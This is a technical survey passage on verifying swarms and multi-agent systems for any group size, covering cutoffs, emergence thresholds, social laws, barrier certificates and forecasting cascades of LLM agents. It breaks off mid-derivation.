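No algorithm can decide, for every interaction rule, whether a safety property holds for every number of units. Aspnes and Ruppert's line of units helps to explain why. Each unit stores one symbol of a computer's memory, so a line of $n$ units can run any program that needs at most $n$ symbols. Suppose a unit enters a state called "finished" if the program ends, and the line stops if it runs out of memory. The safety property that no unit ever enters "finished" then holds for every $n$ exactly when the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program runs forever.

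Checking sizes one after another can't prove that the rule works for every size. The search will eventually find a size at which the rule fails, if one exists, but otherwise it never ends.

Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions on the units and the properties that make the question decidable. For example, it is decidable whether a population protocol is well specified. Much of the work on robots comes from Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London.

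### Two robots that settle every size

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) build every agent from one template. The template lists a finite set of states, the starting state, the actions available in each state and the state each action leads to. The agents can interact only by all performing the same action together; otherwise, a single agent acts alone.

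The properties are limited too. They may use "always" and "eventually", but not "at the next step", because counting steps can reveal how many agents there are. For instance, if each of $n$ agents has to act alone once before a joint action, the joint action comes at step $n+1$.

Under these limits, a property that refers to $k$ agents holds in every group of $k$ or more exactly when it holds in a group of $k$. A group size that settles the question for all larger ones is a cutoff. The proof has two halves:

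- Take any run of a large group and delete all but $k$ agents. The rest is a possible run of the small group, since the deleted agents only acted alone or joined actions that the $k$ agents also performed.
- Take any run of the small group and add agents that copy agent 1, repeating each of its solo actions straight after it. Whenever agent 1 can join a joint action, so can its copies, so they never hold up the group.

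Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried this on robots that each move along their own track, with a position sensor that may be wrong by one. A robot halts when its sensor reads 3 or more, and should end up in the goal region, which is positions 2 to 4. All robots that have not halted move forward one position before any of them moves again. One property they checked was that a halted robot knows that every other robot is in the goal region. (In this logic, a robot knows a fact if it is true in every reachable state of the group that looks the same to that robot.) The property refers to two robots, so the cutoff is 2. The property holds, but a halted robot does not know that the others have halted, because their sensors may have shown lower values.

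For comparison, Kouvaros and Lomuscio also checked larger groups directly, using the model checker MCMAS:

| Robots | States of the group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 s |
| 30 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 18 s |
| 60 | $3.6 \times 10^{57}$ | 868 s |
| 90 | model not built | stopped after an hour |

The two-robot check settled the question for any number of robots, which a 90-robot check would not have done even if completed. This is an easy example, though, because robots on separate tracks do little more than wait for one another.

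Later work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio allows more kinds of interaction, including with an environment, which is another machine that represents everything outside the agents. According to *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020), the problem remains decidable if agents act alone or all together, or if all the agents built from one template act together with the environment. If a single agent can interact with the environment by itself, the method gives an answer only if it can first establish that a cutoff exists.

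### The emergence threshold

Many swarm properties appear only in groups above a certain size, so requiring them at every size would be too strict. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) therefore defines an emergence threshold as a number $t$ such that every group of $t$ or more units has the property. Smaller groups may also have it, and $t$ need not be the smallest such number.

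Their template describes a robot on a square grid that wraps around. The robot's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment, and the set of actions its neighbours just performed. Because this is a set, the robot can respond to some neighbour having turned, but not to how many did. Adding a robot that exactly copies another therefore makes no difference to the rest, so a larger group can do everything a smaller one can.

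As the group grows, it can produce more kinds of run, but a given property can distinguish only a limited number of them. The procedure finds a size beyond which additional robots no longer matter:

1. Build an abstract model. It keeps the full state of the few robots that the property refers to. For all the others, it records only which local states are occupied, so one robot in a state looks the same as a hundred.
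2. Unfold this model into a tree of runs, and cut off each branch once it has repeated a cycle often enough. The required number of repetitions depends on how deeply the property nests its temporal operators.
3. Count the robots needed to carry out each branch. Suppose that robots leave a local state by three different moves, after robots arrived there by only one. Then the branch needs at least two more robots. Add up these numbers along each branch, take the largest total and add the robots that the property refers to.

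The result is a size $t$ such that either all groups of $t$ or more units have the property or none do. Ordinary model checking at size $t$ then shows which is the case.

This procedure always ends with a correct answer, but it can require an enormous amount of computation. The alpha robot has 200 local states on a 5 × 5 grid, so there are $2^{200} - 1$, or about $10^{60}$, possible sets of occupied states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left implementing it to future work.

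### The Beta algorithm

They illustrated the procedure on Nembrini's Beta algorithm, the successor to the alpha algorithm. In their simplified version, a robot follows these rules:

1. If a neighbour has just gone out of range, count how many of the remaining neighbours still have the lost robot in range. If the count is below a threshold, $\beta$, turn through 180°.
2. Otherwise, if the number of neighbours has increased, turn 90° in a random direction.
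3. Otherwise, move forward one square.

The grid was 5 × 5, the communication range was one square and $\beta$ was 0. Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked whether every robot knows that it will eventually become permanently connected to every other robot, directly or through other robots. They calculated a threshold of 16 and stated that a model checker would find the property false for 16 robots. It is therefore false for every larger group, which no amount of simulation or fixed-size checking alone could establish. This means that adding robots to a swarm of 16 or more will never guarantee a stable cluster.

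It is less clear how much the result reveals about real robots. Taken literally, the first rule never applies when the threshold is 0, because no count is below 0, and robots that never turn back are unlikely to stay together. Perhaps the rule was meant to apply when the count is *at most* $\beta$. The model must also let robots share squares, since the result covers groups of more than 25 robots on 25 squares. The model treats random turns as free choices, so the failure may depend on an endless series of unhelpful turns that has probability zero, as in some of the alpha checks by Antuña and colleagues.

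### Robots that make random choices

In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) replaced free choices with probabilities. Their method covers properties such as "with probability at least 0.9, robot 1 is connected to the swarm within ten steps". Every property needs a time limit, so the method cannot show that something never happens or that it eventually happens.

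In a large enough group, each action possible at a given step will almost certainly be taken by at least one robot. Lomuscio and Pirovano's abstract model therefore assumes that every possible action occurs. Suppose the required probability is $x$ and the abstract model gives $y$. If $y > x$, the property emerges in large groups, and if $y < x$, it does not. If $y = x$, checking the smallest group that the property can describe determines whether the property emerges.

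A threshold is then the number of robots needed to make it likely enough that every possible route is used by at least one robot. This resembles working out how many packets of cards someone has to buy to collect a full set.

Their example was a swarm that has to visit every cell of a grid. Each cell stores a number. A robot adds one to the number in its own cell, reads the numbers in the four adjacent cells and moves to the lowest, breaking ties at random. All the robots start in the same corner, and each move takes three steps.

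| Grid | Steps allowed | Threshold for 50% | Threshold for 95% | Threshold for 99% | Time to find each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 20 robots | 38 robots | 51 robots | 2.3 s |
| 5 × 5 | 13 | 85 robots | 145 robots | 183 robots | 81 s |

The figures for the small grid are easy to check. A robot can reach every cell within two moves, and in the abstract model it has eight equally likely routes. The probability that 51 robots leave some route unused is about $8 \times (7/8)^{51}$, or 0.9%. Fewer robots would probably be enough, because four of the cells can each be reached by two routes. For a 10 × 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to show that large swarms have at least a 25% chance of covering every cell within 31 steps, but it timed out before finding a threshold.

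In 2019, Lomuscio and Pirovano removed the time limit and let robots act one at a time. This makes the problem undecidable, so their method can confirm a probability bound but not refute one. If an event has a probability of at most $x$ in the abstract model, the same holds for every group larger than the number of robots the property names. If the probability is higher than $x$, the result is inconclusive, because the abstract model includes runs that no finite group could produce. The method therefore cannot verify voting swarms, which reach agreement only because they have a finite number of members.

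They applied the method to foraging robots. A resting robot starts searching with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 per step. The food is up to three steps away, and a robot that finds nothing within three steps goes home. For any number of robots, the probability that the swarm brings home two items is at most 0.5 within six steps, 0.75 within eight and 0.99 within 14.

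These are upper limits on how well the swarm can do, even with the most favourable choice of which robot acts next, so they do not guarantee that it brings anything home. The same kind of limit would be more useful if it applied to accidents. A step in this model is one action by one robot, not a unit of time, so six steps allow only six actions in the whole swarm. This helps explain why a limit can hold for any number of robots.

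Computing time no longer depends on the size of the group, but it still depends on the size of the template. The abstract model for these robots had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. When Lomuscio and Pirovano raised both the search time and the distance to the food from three steps to four, the tool exceeded its 150-second limit.

### Searching backwards from an unsafe state

Felli and colleagues check safety properties without a cutoff. They describe the group using lists, such as a list of every robot's position, without fixing how long the lists are. The search starts from the unsafe states and works backwards to the states that could lead to them. If it reaches a permitted starting state, the system is unsafe. If it stops finding new states without reaching one, the system is safe for every group size.

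An SMT solver handles each step. The solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula about data such as numbers and lists can be true. A single formula, such as "at least two robots are at waypoint B", can describe infinitely many states.

In the running example, robots attack a position defended by a cannon and must pass through waypoint A or B. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other, but a shot is certain to hit only one of the robots there. It can always stop a single attacker by blocking A and firing at B. Two attackers that reach B together may get through, so a check with one robot would have missed the danger.

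Any answer the search gives is correct, but the search may go on forever. Felli and colleagues prove that it ends if the conditions for each action and the description of the unsafe states have a restricted form, which they call locality. A designer can check for this form in the text of the rules before running anything.

### Units controlled by neural networks

A neural network replaces part of the template with a large formula produced by training. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends parameterised verification to agents in which a network interprets the surroundings and an ordinary program determines which actions are available.

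One example is a colony that needs at least one guard. In one version, guarding costs an agent 1 point of health and resting restores 1, but everyone loses 2 if nobody guards. Two agents start with 2 points each, and the network determines whether an agent is fit to guard. If one guards and the other rests, they have 1 and 3 points, and can return to 2 each by swapping roles. If both guard, they drop to 1 point each and are too weak to guard again, so nobody guards in the next round and both die.

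The method can check such a colony for any number of agents, or look for an emergence threshold. It again requires agents to respond to which actions occurred, not to how many agents performed them. It also covers only a fixed number of steps, because verification without a time limit is undecidable for these agents even when their number is fixed.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) addresses properties without a time limit, such as always staying in a safe region, for agents whose networks have memory. Most earlier methods had at least two of these restrictions: a single agent, a limited time, a predictable environment, or networks without memory. The new method applies to several agents but does not prove results for every group size.

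The networks in such work are far smaller than language models. In the guarding game, the network turns little more than an agent's health into one of three outcomes. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output 0 otherwise. A common way to verify such a network is to translate it into linear inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit at each step. For two agents with 100 ReLU units each, ten steps require 2,000 such variables, or up to $2^{2000}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, but the problem still grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of steps.

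### When some robots fail

If every robot follows the template, an emergence threshold implies that adding robots never does harm once the group is large enough. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) showed in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* that adding robots can do harm when some robots in the group are faulty.

Ten e-puck robots travelled as a group towards an infrared beacon. A robot can sense whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not where the light comes from. Robots at the front shade those behind them, and a lit robot keeps slightly further away from its neighbours than a shaded one does. This difference moves the group towards the beacon. A robot that has not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre, which keeps the group together. In experiments, the swarm needed at least five robots to make progress.

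A robot that fails completely is just an obstacle. But if only its motors fail, it keeps sending the infrared signal that attracts the others, and so acts as an anchor. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to get away from failed robots, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Mean time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to leave a given spot behind) | 328 s |
| One robot fails completely | 387 s |
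| Two robots fail completely | 453 s |
| One robot's motors fail | 879 s |
| Two robots' motors fail | 1,279 s |

With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and left up to three healthy robots behind.

To estimate reliability, Bjerknes and Winfield treated the swarm as a "k-out-of-N" system, which works as long as at least $k$ of its $N$ robots do. If robots fail independently, and after an average time of $m$, each still works at time $t$ with probability $p = e^{-t/m}$. The probability that at least $k$ still work is

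$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

The calculation uses eight hours for $m$, a figure from a study of 13 robots made by three manufacturers. With $N = 10$ and $k = 5$, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300. If five working robots were enough for a swarm of any size, a larger swarm would be more reliable.

But faulty robots also delay the working ones. Since the swarm always escaped from one robot with failed motors but not always from two, Bjerknes and Winfield set $k$ at 90% of $N$. They calculated that the escape time grows in proportion to $N$, because a larger swarm is wider and slower. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, which gives 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm. Reliability is then the probability that at least 90% of the robots keep working for the whole escape time. It is about 97% for 10 robots, 89% for 20 and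 50% for 40.

The decline comes from the longer escape time, not the 90% requirement. Over a fixed half hour, the probability that at least 90% of the robots keep working rises from 88% for 10 robots to 96% for 100. The forecast for large swarms is quite uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments with ten robots and assumes every failure is of the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield note that the 90% figure may not hold for larger swarms.

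A verification engineer can include faults in the template, for instance a state in which the motors have stopped but the robot still signals. An abstract model that records only which states are occupied is not enough, because it looks the same whether one robot is broken or nearly all are. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano asked in 2018 how large a share of faulty agents a rule can tolerate, whatever the size of the group. A proven figure for this share could replace the estimated 90% in the reliability calculation, provided that the template describes how the robots actually fail.

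### A finite, known template

Parameterised verification removes the limit on the number of units, but it still needs a complete description of one unit, and most of its methods require that unit to have finitely many states. An LLM agent meets this second condition only formally, because its possible input texts are finite in number but far too many to list. The abstract model would have to deal with sets of texts instead. The agent's rule is also the language model itself, which is much too large for a checker to use, and users whose provider keeps the model's parameters private cannot access them at all.

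The argument that extra agents can copy existing ones also fails, because it holds only if agents cannot distinguish one neighbour doing something from five doing it. An LLM agent that receives the same warning five times may well act differently from one that receives it once, so adding an identical agent can change what the others do. Software that passes messages between the agents could solve this problem by removing names and duplicates, but the designer would still have no template to check.

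## Deriving local rules from a required group behaviour

Engineers must design a local rule before they can verify it. They still have no general method for deriving one from a group's goal, but several partial methods exist. These methods differ in how much of the rule they produce and in how they avoid rules that keep the group safe only by preventing it from doing useful work.

### Starting from the property

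Swarm engineers usually write a rule, watch what the swarm does and adjust the rule until they like the result. Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014), in *Property-Driven Design for Robot Swarms*, call this "code-and-fix". Their alternative has four phases:

1. State the required properties in a formal logic.
2. Build a coarse model of the swarm and improve it until a model checker confirms the properties.
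3. Use the model as a blueprint for the robots' program, run that program in simulation and compare the results.
4. Run the program on physical robots and compare again.

If a comparison fails, the designer corrects the model and repeats the check.

Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues had already taken a gathering task through all four phases in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics* (2012). The arena had two black spots on a white floor, each big enough for the whole swarm, and the robots had no map. The first property was that all the robots are on the same spot at some point in the first 1,000 seconds, with the highest possible probability. The second was that a complete cluster then lasts at least 10 seconds, with a probability of at least 0.67.

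The model leaves out positions and tracks only the number of robots on each spot and on the white floor. At each step, a robot on the white floor reaches a given spot with a probability equal to that spot's share of the arena, which is about 0.08 for the smallest arena. Under the first rule, a robot stops when it reaches a spot and then leaves with a fixed probability per step. In the model checker PRISM, the best leaving probability for 10 robots was 0.05, which gave a 75% chance of gathering in time. But the second property failed. If a step lasts one second, ten robots that each stay with probability 0.95 at each step will all stay for ten seconds with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%.

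Brambilla and colleagues then borrowed an idea from research on cockroaches and made a robot more likely to stay when it senses more robots around it. The probability of staying is a constant multiplied by the number of robots present, including the robot itself. (The paper prints this as the formula for leaving, but describes the constant as a staying probability, and only that reading makes robots cluster.) PRISM again found the best constant for each group size, and the second property now held for all of them. These are the results for the first property:

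| Robots | Model, fixed chance of leaving | Model, chance depends on neighbours | Simulation | Model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs | not needed |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs | 0.01 |

The rule may explain part of the decline in larger groups. With the constant at 0.22, a robot in a cluster of five always stays, since $5 \times 0.22$ is more than 1. A complete cluster therefore never breaks up, but a group split into two clusters of five also stays split.

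The simulated swarms did worse than the model predicted because robots got in one another's way, so Brambilla and colleagues lowered the model's probability of reaching a spot until its results matched the simulations. Because the model was adjusted to fit these runs, the match doesn't count as a prediction. For 20 robots, the areas in the paper give a probability of 0.04, but the model started from 0.0625, so part of the original gap between model and simulation may come from a mistake or a misprint. The model did correctly predict which constant would work best in simulation.

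In the last phase, ten e-pucks met both properties in all ten runs. This result gives 95% confidence only that the robots' success rate is above 74%.

Property-driven design keeps the group useful by including the task among the properties, so robots that never moved would fail the first property. However, the method does not derive the rule. PRISM can tune a number, but the designer had to think of counting neighbours and must also turn the model into a program.

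### Assembling a rule from modules

A computer can search for the whole rule if the designer supplies the parts. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) defines a small set of modules for the e-puck robot. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach a light, move away from it, approach other robots, and move away from them. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor or a large number of neighbours. A search program connects up to four behaviours by up to 16 transitions, sets the modules' parameters and keeps the combination that scores best on the task in simulation. The result is a probabilistic finite-state machine that a person can read. The gathering rule above would fit this format, with each robot exploring until the floor is black, stopping, and exploring again if it has few neighbours.

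There are still far too many combinations to try. If each of 16 transitions uses one of six conditions and leads to one of the three other states, there are about $10^{23}$ machines, not counting parameter settings. The modules restrict the kinds of behaviour the search can produce much more than they reduce the number of candidates.

Francesca and colleagues compared this first version, called Vanilla, with EvoStick on two tasks, gathering and foraging. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. The evolved networks scored higher in simulation, but Vanilla's state machines scored higher on the physical robots. Roboticists call such differences between simulated and real performance the reality gap.

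*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison on five new tasks with 20 e-pucks and added human designers. Vanilla again did better than EvoStick but not better than the humans, whose designs also lost performance on the physical robots. Francesca and colleagues suspected that Vanilla's search algorithm was limiting its performance, so they replaced it with a stronger one, kept the modules unchanged and called the result Chocolate. Chocolate outperformed both Vanilla and the human designers, which shows that on these tasks the modules allowed better rules than Vanilla could find.

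### Why a narrower choice of rules transfers better

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains because the permitted models cannot represent the truth. Variance measures how much the fitted model depends on the particular examples used to fit it. A very flexible model has little bias but high variance, because it also fits chance features of its examples.

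In his doctoral thesis, Francesca applies this to robots, with the simulator taking the place of the examples. A network that can turn any reading into any pair of wheel speeds can exploit details that exist only in the simulator, such as exactly how two robots slide past each other when they touch. A machine built from modules such as "approach other robots" has fewer ways to exploit these details, so it scores lower in the simulator but its performance drops less when it is moved to real robots.

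Researchers at IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory behind AutoMoDe, also produced this fall in performance without robots. They designed controllers with Chocolate and EvoStick in one simulation and tested them in a second, which they called "pseudo-reality" (IRIDIA, *Supplementary Information*). This supports Francesca's argument, because it means that performance can fall when the real world differs from the simulator, even if it is no more complicated.

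The restriction lowers performance wherever a task needs something the modules lack. Vanilla's robots cannot send each other messages with content, and they store little more than which behaviour they are carrying out. Researchers later developed a specialised method, *AutoMoDe-Mate*, for missions that require robots to spread out in a particular way, and tested it on three such missions with 20 e-pucks. Changing how the modules are connected helped less. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* replaced the finite-state machine with a tree, and in many settings this produced no better solutions.

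AutoMoDe keeps the group useful because its search maximises a task score. It provides no guarantee, since the score comes from a sample of simulated runs. But an engineer can translate a four-state machine into a model that a model checker can check, which is much harder to do with an evolved network.

### Useful social laws

Both methods so far assume one designer who writes every robot's program for one known task. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered robots that have different programmers and receive goals while working. Their example was a plan for about 100 mobile robots in a Stanford building, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody could write all these programs together, and robots that had to negotiate at every encounter would have little time for anything else. The programmers could instead agree on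 a few prohibitions in advance, such as never driving on the left of a path.

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint as a pair $(a, \varphi)$, which forbids action $a$ in every state where condition $\varphi$ is true. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. A legal plan picks a permitted action in every state. The designer also lists the focal states, which are the situations that an agent may need to get to or start from. If $F$ is the set of focal states, a law is useful when

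$$\text{for all } s_1, s_2 \in F \text{ there is a legal plan whose every execution from } s_1 \text{ reaches } s_2$$

"Every execution" covers everything that the other agents might do while obeying the law. The definition therefore rules out laws so permissive that other agents can spoil any plan, as well as laws so strict that an agent has no plan left, such as a ban on all movement. The definition needs no separate clause for collisions, provided that a collision stops an agent from reaching its goal.

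The main example is an $n$ by $n$ grid with fewer than $n$ robots that all move simultaneously. Each robot receives destinations at random moments, and robots collide if they occupy the same square. The simplest law requires every robot to follow the same winding path, which visits all the squares and returns to its start. Robots moving along this path at the same speed never collide and do not need to sense anything. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring square.

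A faster law also prevents all collisions without sensing. Each robot crosses from near the bottom right corner to the top left corner by any shortest route, then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. Every step of the crossing brings a robot one square closer to the top left corner, so a robot that set out earlier is always ahead, whatever routes the two have chosen. A lap takes $4n - 4$ steps, and a robot can reach any destination within $4n$ steps. On the 100 by 100 grid that is 400 steps, about 25 times faster than under the previous law. A robot can also plan its crossing to pass through several destinations.

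A third law, for robots that can detect others on adjacent squares, resembles ordinary traffic more closely. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. Robots may turn only a few times before they leave the streets for the block that contains their destination. With at most about $\sqrt{n}$ robots, a trip that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid takes at most $t + 2n$, plus terms that become negligible on large grids. A trip of length $n$ therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Robots spend much of the extra time waiting, which uses no energy in this model, so on long trips they use hardly more energy than they would alone.

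### Finding a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these traffic laws by hand and proved that they work. They also showed that finding a useful law from a description of the agents is an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a corridor. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. Each clause becomes one step of the corridor, which the agent can pass with an action named after any of the clause's three parts. The action "x" works only if the law forbids "not x", and vice versa. A law that lets the agent reach the end therefore gives a consistent choice of true and false that solves the puzzle. Finding such a choice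 is a standard NP-complete problem.

This result is less discouraging because the designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work. The problem also becomes tractable when an agent's state consists of separate components, such as position and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each component.

The size of the problem depends on the number of states of one agent, not of the whole group, so the method avoids the state-space explosion of model checking. It does this by assuming that the designer already knows what each action can lead to under each law, for example that a left turn at a junction succeeds if everyone follows the traffic rules. Establishing such facts was the difficult part for the grid.

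Several laws may be useful for the same agents. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) prefer the one with the fewest constraints because it leaves agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

All these guarantees require every agent to obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do. Tennenholtz (1998) added that agents with different designers may have good reason to disobey, because a law can be irrational for some of them.

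### Correcting actions as they happen

Software between a robot's program and its motors can enforce a safety constraint regardless of what the program does. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017), each robot runs any program its designer chooses, and the software changes the program's commands only when a collision is close.

Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between robots $i$ and $j$, $c_{ij}$ the speed at which they are approaching each other, $D_s$ the smallest distance allowed, and $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ their maximum accelerations. The pair is safe while

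$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)(d_{ij} - D_s)} - c_{ij} \ge 0$$

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two can still stop in time if both brake as hard as they can. If each can brake at 0.5 m/s² and they are half a metre further apart than $D_s$, they may approach each other at up to 1 m/s.

To keep $h_{ij}$ from becoming negative, Wang and colleagues limit how fast it may fall:

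$$\frac{dh_{ij}}{dt} \ge -\gamma h_{ij}^3$$

When $h_{ij}$ is large, this constraint hardly restricts the robots. As $h_{ij}$ approaches zero, the rate at which it is allowed to decrease also approaches zero, so a pair that starts safe stays safe. The constant $\gamma$ determines how late the correction begins.

At any given moment, the positions and velocities are known, and the condition is then a linear inequality in the accelerations, $A_{ij}u \le b_{ij}$, where $u$ lists the accelerations of all the robots. If $\hat{u}_i$ is the acceleration that robot $i$'s own program asks for, the software solves

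$$\min_u \sum_i \lVert u_i - \hat{u}_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_{ij}u \le b_{ij} \text{ for all } i \ne j, \quad \lVert u_i \rVert_\infty \le \alpha_i$$

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve many times per second. If the requested accelerations already satisfy every constraint, the robots carry them out unchanged. Otherwise, they carry out the closest accelerations that do. Staying close to the requested accelerations keeps the group useful, although it does not guarantee progress on the task.

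The version above needs a central computer, but the robots can divide the work. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), each robot in a pair takes a share of the constraint in proportion to its maximum acceleration, and the two shares add up to the full constraint. A robot needs to consider only others within a certain distance, because those further away cannot become dangerous without first coming within that distance. It can use an estimate of how hard its neighbours can brake, as long as the estimate is never too high.

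Wang and colleagues tested the method with three small robots that could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and a large one limited to 0.5 m/s². The robots had to swap places across a rectangle, and their programs did not account for collisions. In any pair with the large robot, the small one carried 80% of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going through the middle, and all four reached their destinations.

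The software can correct a program without information about how the program works, so it also suits code written by strangers. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people elsewhere run their own code on its robots, uses barrier certificates for this purpose (*Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, 2016). *HI-GVF* (2025) applies barrier certificates to robots that move in formation under partial human control.

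### Why safe pairs make a safe group

A group is free of collisions exactly when no two of its members collide, so keeping every pair safe keeps the whole group safe. For 100 robots, this means 4,950 conditions on pairs, far fewer than the number of states the group can be in.

The argument also holds only if some command satisfies all the conditions at once. A robot with others closing in from both sides may be unable to avoid one without moving towards the other. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that in crowded situations the constraints can conflict and leave the quadratic program without a solution. In 2017 they added emergency braking for such cases and stated that it always prevents a collision. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) also guarantees safety only as long as the program has a solution. The guarantee also depends on the robots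 measuring positions and speeds accurately and moving as the equations predict.

Robots lose some speed when they brake or take a detour to stay safe, and sometimes they fail to finish the task. Suppose two robots meet head-on, each with its destination directly behind the other. The smallest change to each command is to slow down, and nothing in the quadratic program favours left or right, so both robots stop safely and stay there. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) notes that someone then has to intervene by hand. Wang and colleagues let robots detect a deadlock and then push them all in a consistent direction, an idea taken from traffic rules. Their barrier certificates provide the safety property, but the researchers had to add this rule, which resembles a social law, for the liveness property.

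### Requirements that do not break into pairs

In the cloakroom that Abeywickrama and colleagues studied, software could keep robots out of the red zone by checking each robot separately, and could enforce the limit of one robot in the amber zone by checking pairs of robots. If the limit were two, checking pairs would not be enough, because three robots in the zone would break the limit even though any two of them would be within it.

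| Requirement | What has to be checked |
|---|---|
| No robot enters the red zone | Each robot |
| No two robots collide | Each pair |
| At most one robot is in the amber zone | Each pair |
| At most two robots are in the amber zone | Each group of three |
| The swarm stays connected | The whole interaction graph |
| All robots gather within 1,000 seconds | The whole group over time |

In general, a limit of $k$ robots requires checks on groups of $k + 1$. With 100 robots and a limit of 10, there are about $10^{14}$ such groups. A central counter would be far simpler, but it needs information that no single robot has. The designer could also divide a limit into individual quotas. If 100 robots may use 1,000 units of energy in total, each could get 10 units and check its own use. The group then never exceeds the total, but a robot that has run out must stop even if the others have plenty left.

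Connectivity allows a similar trade. A swarm can be connected without every pair of robots being in contact, as in a line whose two end robots are out of each other's range. A designer could keep the swarm connected with a condition on pairs: once two robots are in contact, they must stay in contact. But the robots would then gain links as they moved and never lose any, until they could hardly spread out.

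## Predicting a population of LLM agents from one agent's responses

Engineers can measure an LLM agent's rule, even though they can't write it down, if they keep the agent's input small enough. Suppose the surrounding software always gives the agent the same text, except for one or two numbers that describe what its neighbours have done. An engineer can send the model each version of this text many times and record how often it chooses each action. This gives a response function, which is the measured probability that an agent takes each action given what its neighbours have done. The response function replaces the template that parameterised verification needs.

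Like other repeated trials, these measurements support forecasts but not guarantees. An action that never appears in 200 queries could still have a probability of almost 1.5%. If 1,000 agents each made one decision, about 15 of them would then take that action.

### A thousand agents and four posts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents. All the agents ran mistral:7b, a small model with public parameters. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The agent reads the text of a post and a statement that $m$ of the $k$ peers it follows support the post, then answers YES or NO to resharing it. The agent does not remember its earlier answers.

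At the start of a run, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the seeds, share the post. In each round, the software asks every agent that has not yet shared the post, and whose $m$ has risen since its last decision, whether it will share. Agents cannot undo a share, and the cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers. The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and a right to own a gun.

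Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third was heavy-tailed, with three to five contacts for most agents but more than 100 for a rare hub. For nearly every combination of post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting fractions.

To measure the response function $f(m,k)$, they sent the same prompt 200 times for each post and each pair of $m$ and $k$, up to $k = 155$. This took about two million queries per post. Each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.035.

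An agent's probability of sharing a post depends on both how many contacts it has and how many of them have shared the post. When 2 of 10 contacts have shared, the probability is at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 have shared, it is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share once 6 or 7 of them have, while an agent with 152 contacts does so at 12 to 18. The post matters most when an agent has few contacts. When one of three contacts has shared, the probability is 0.82 for the gun post and at most 0.23 for the others.

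### From one agent's answers to a cascade

An agent gets another chance to share each time one more of its contacts does. The probability that it has shared by the time $m$ of them have is therefore

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

If the probability is 0.2 with one sharer and 0.5 with two, then $F(2,k) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

The next step uses mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with averages over the network. Let $q$ be the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. An agent at the end of a link has $k-1$ other contacts, and it shares because of them with probability

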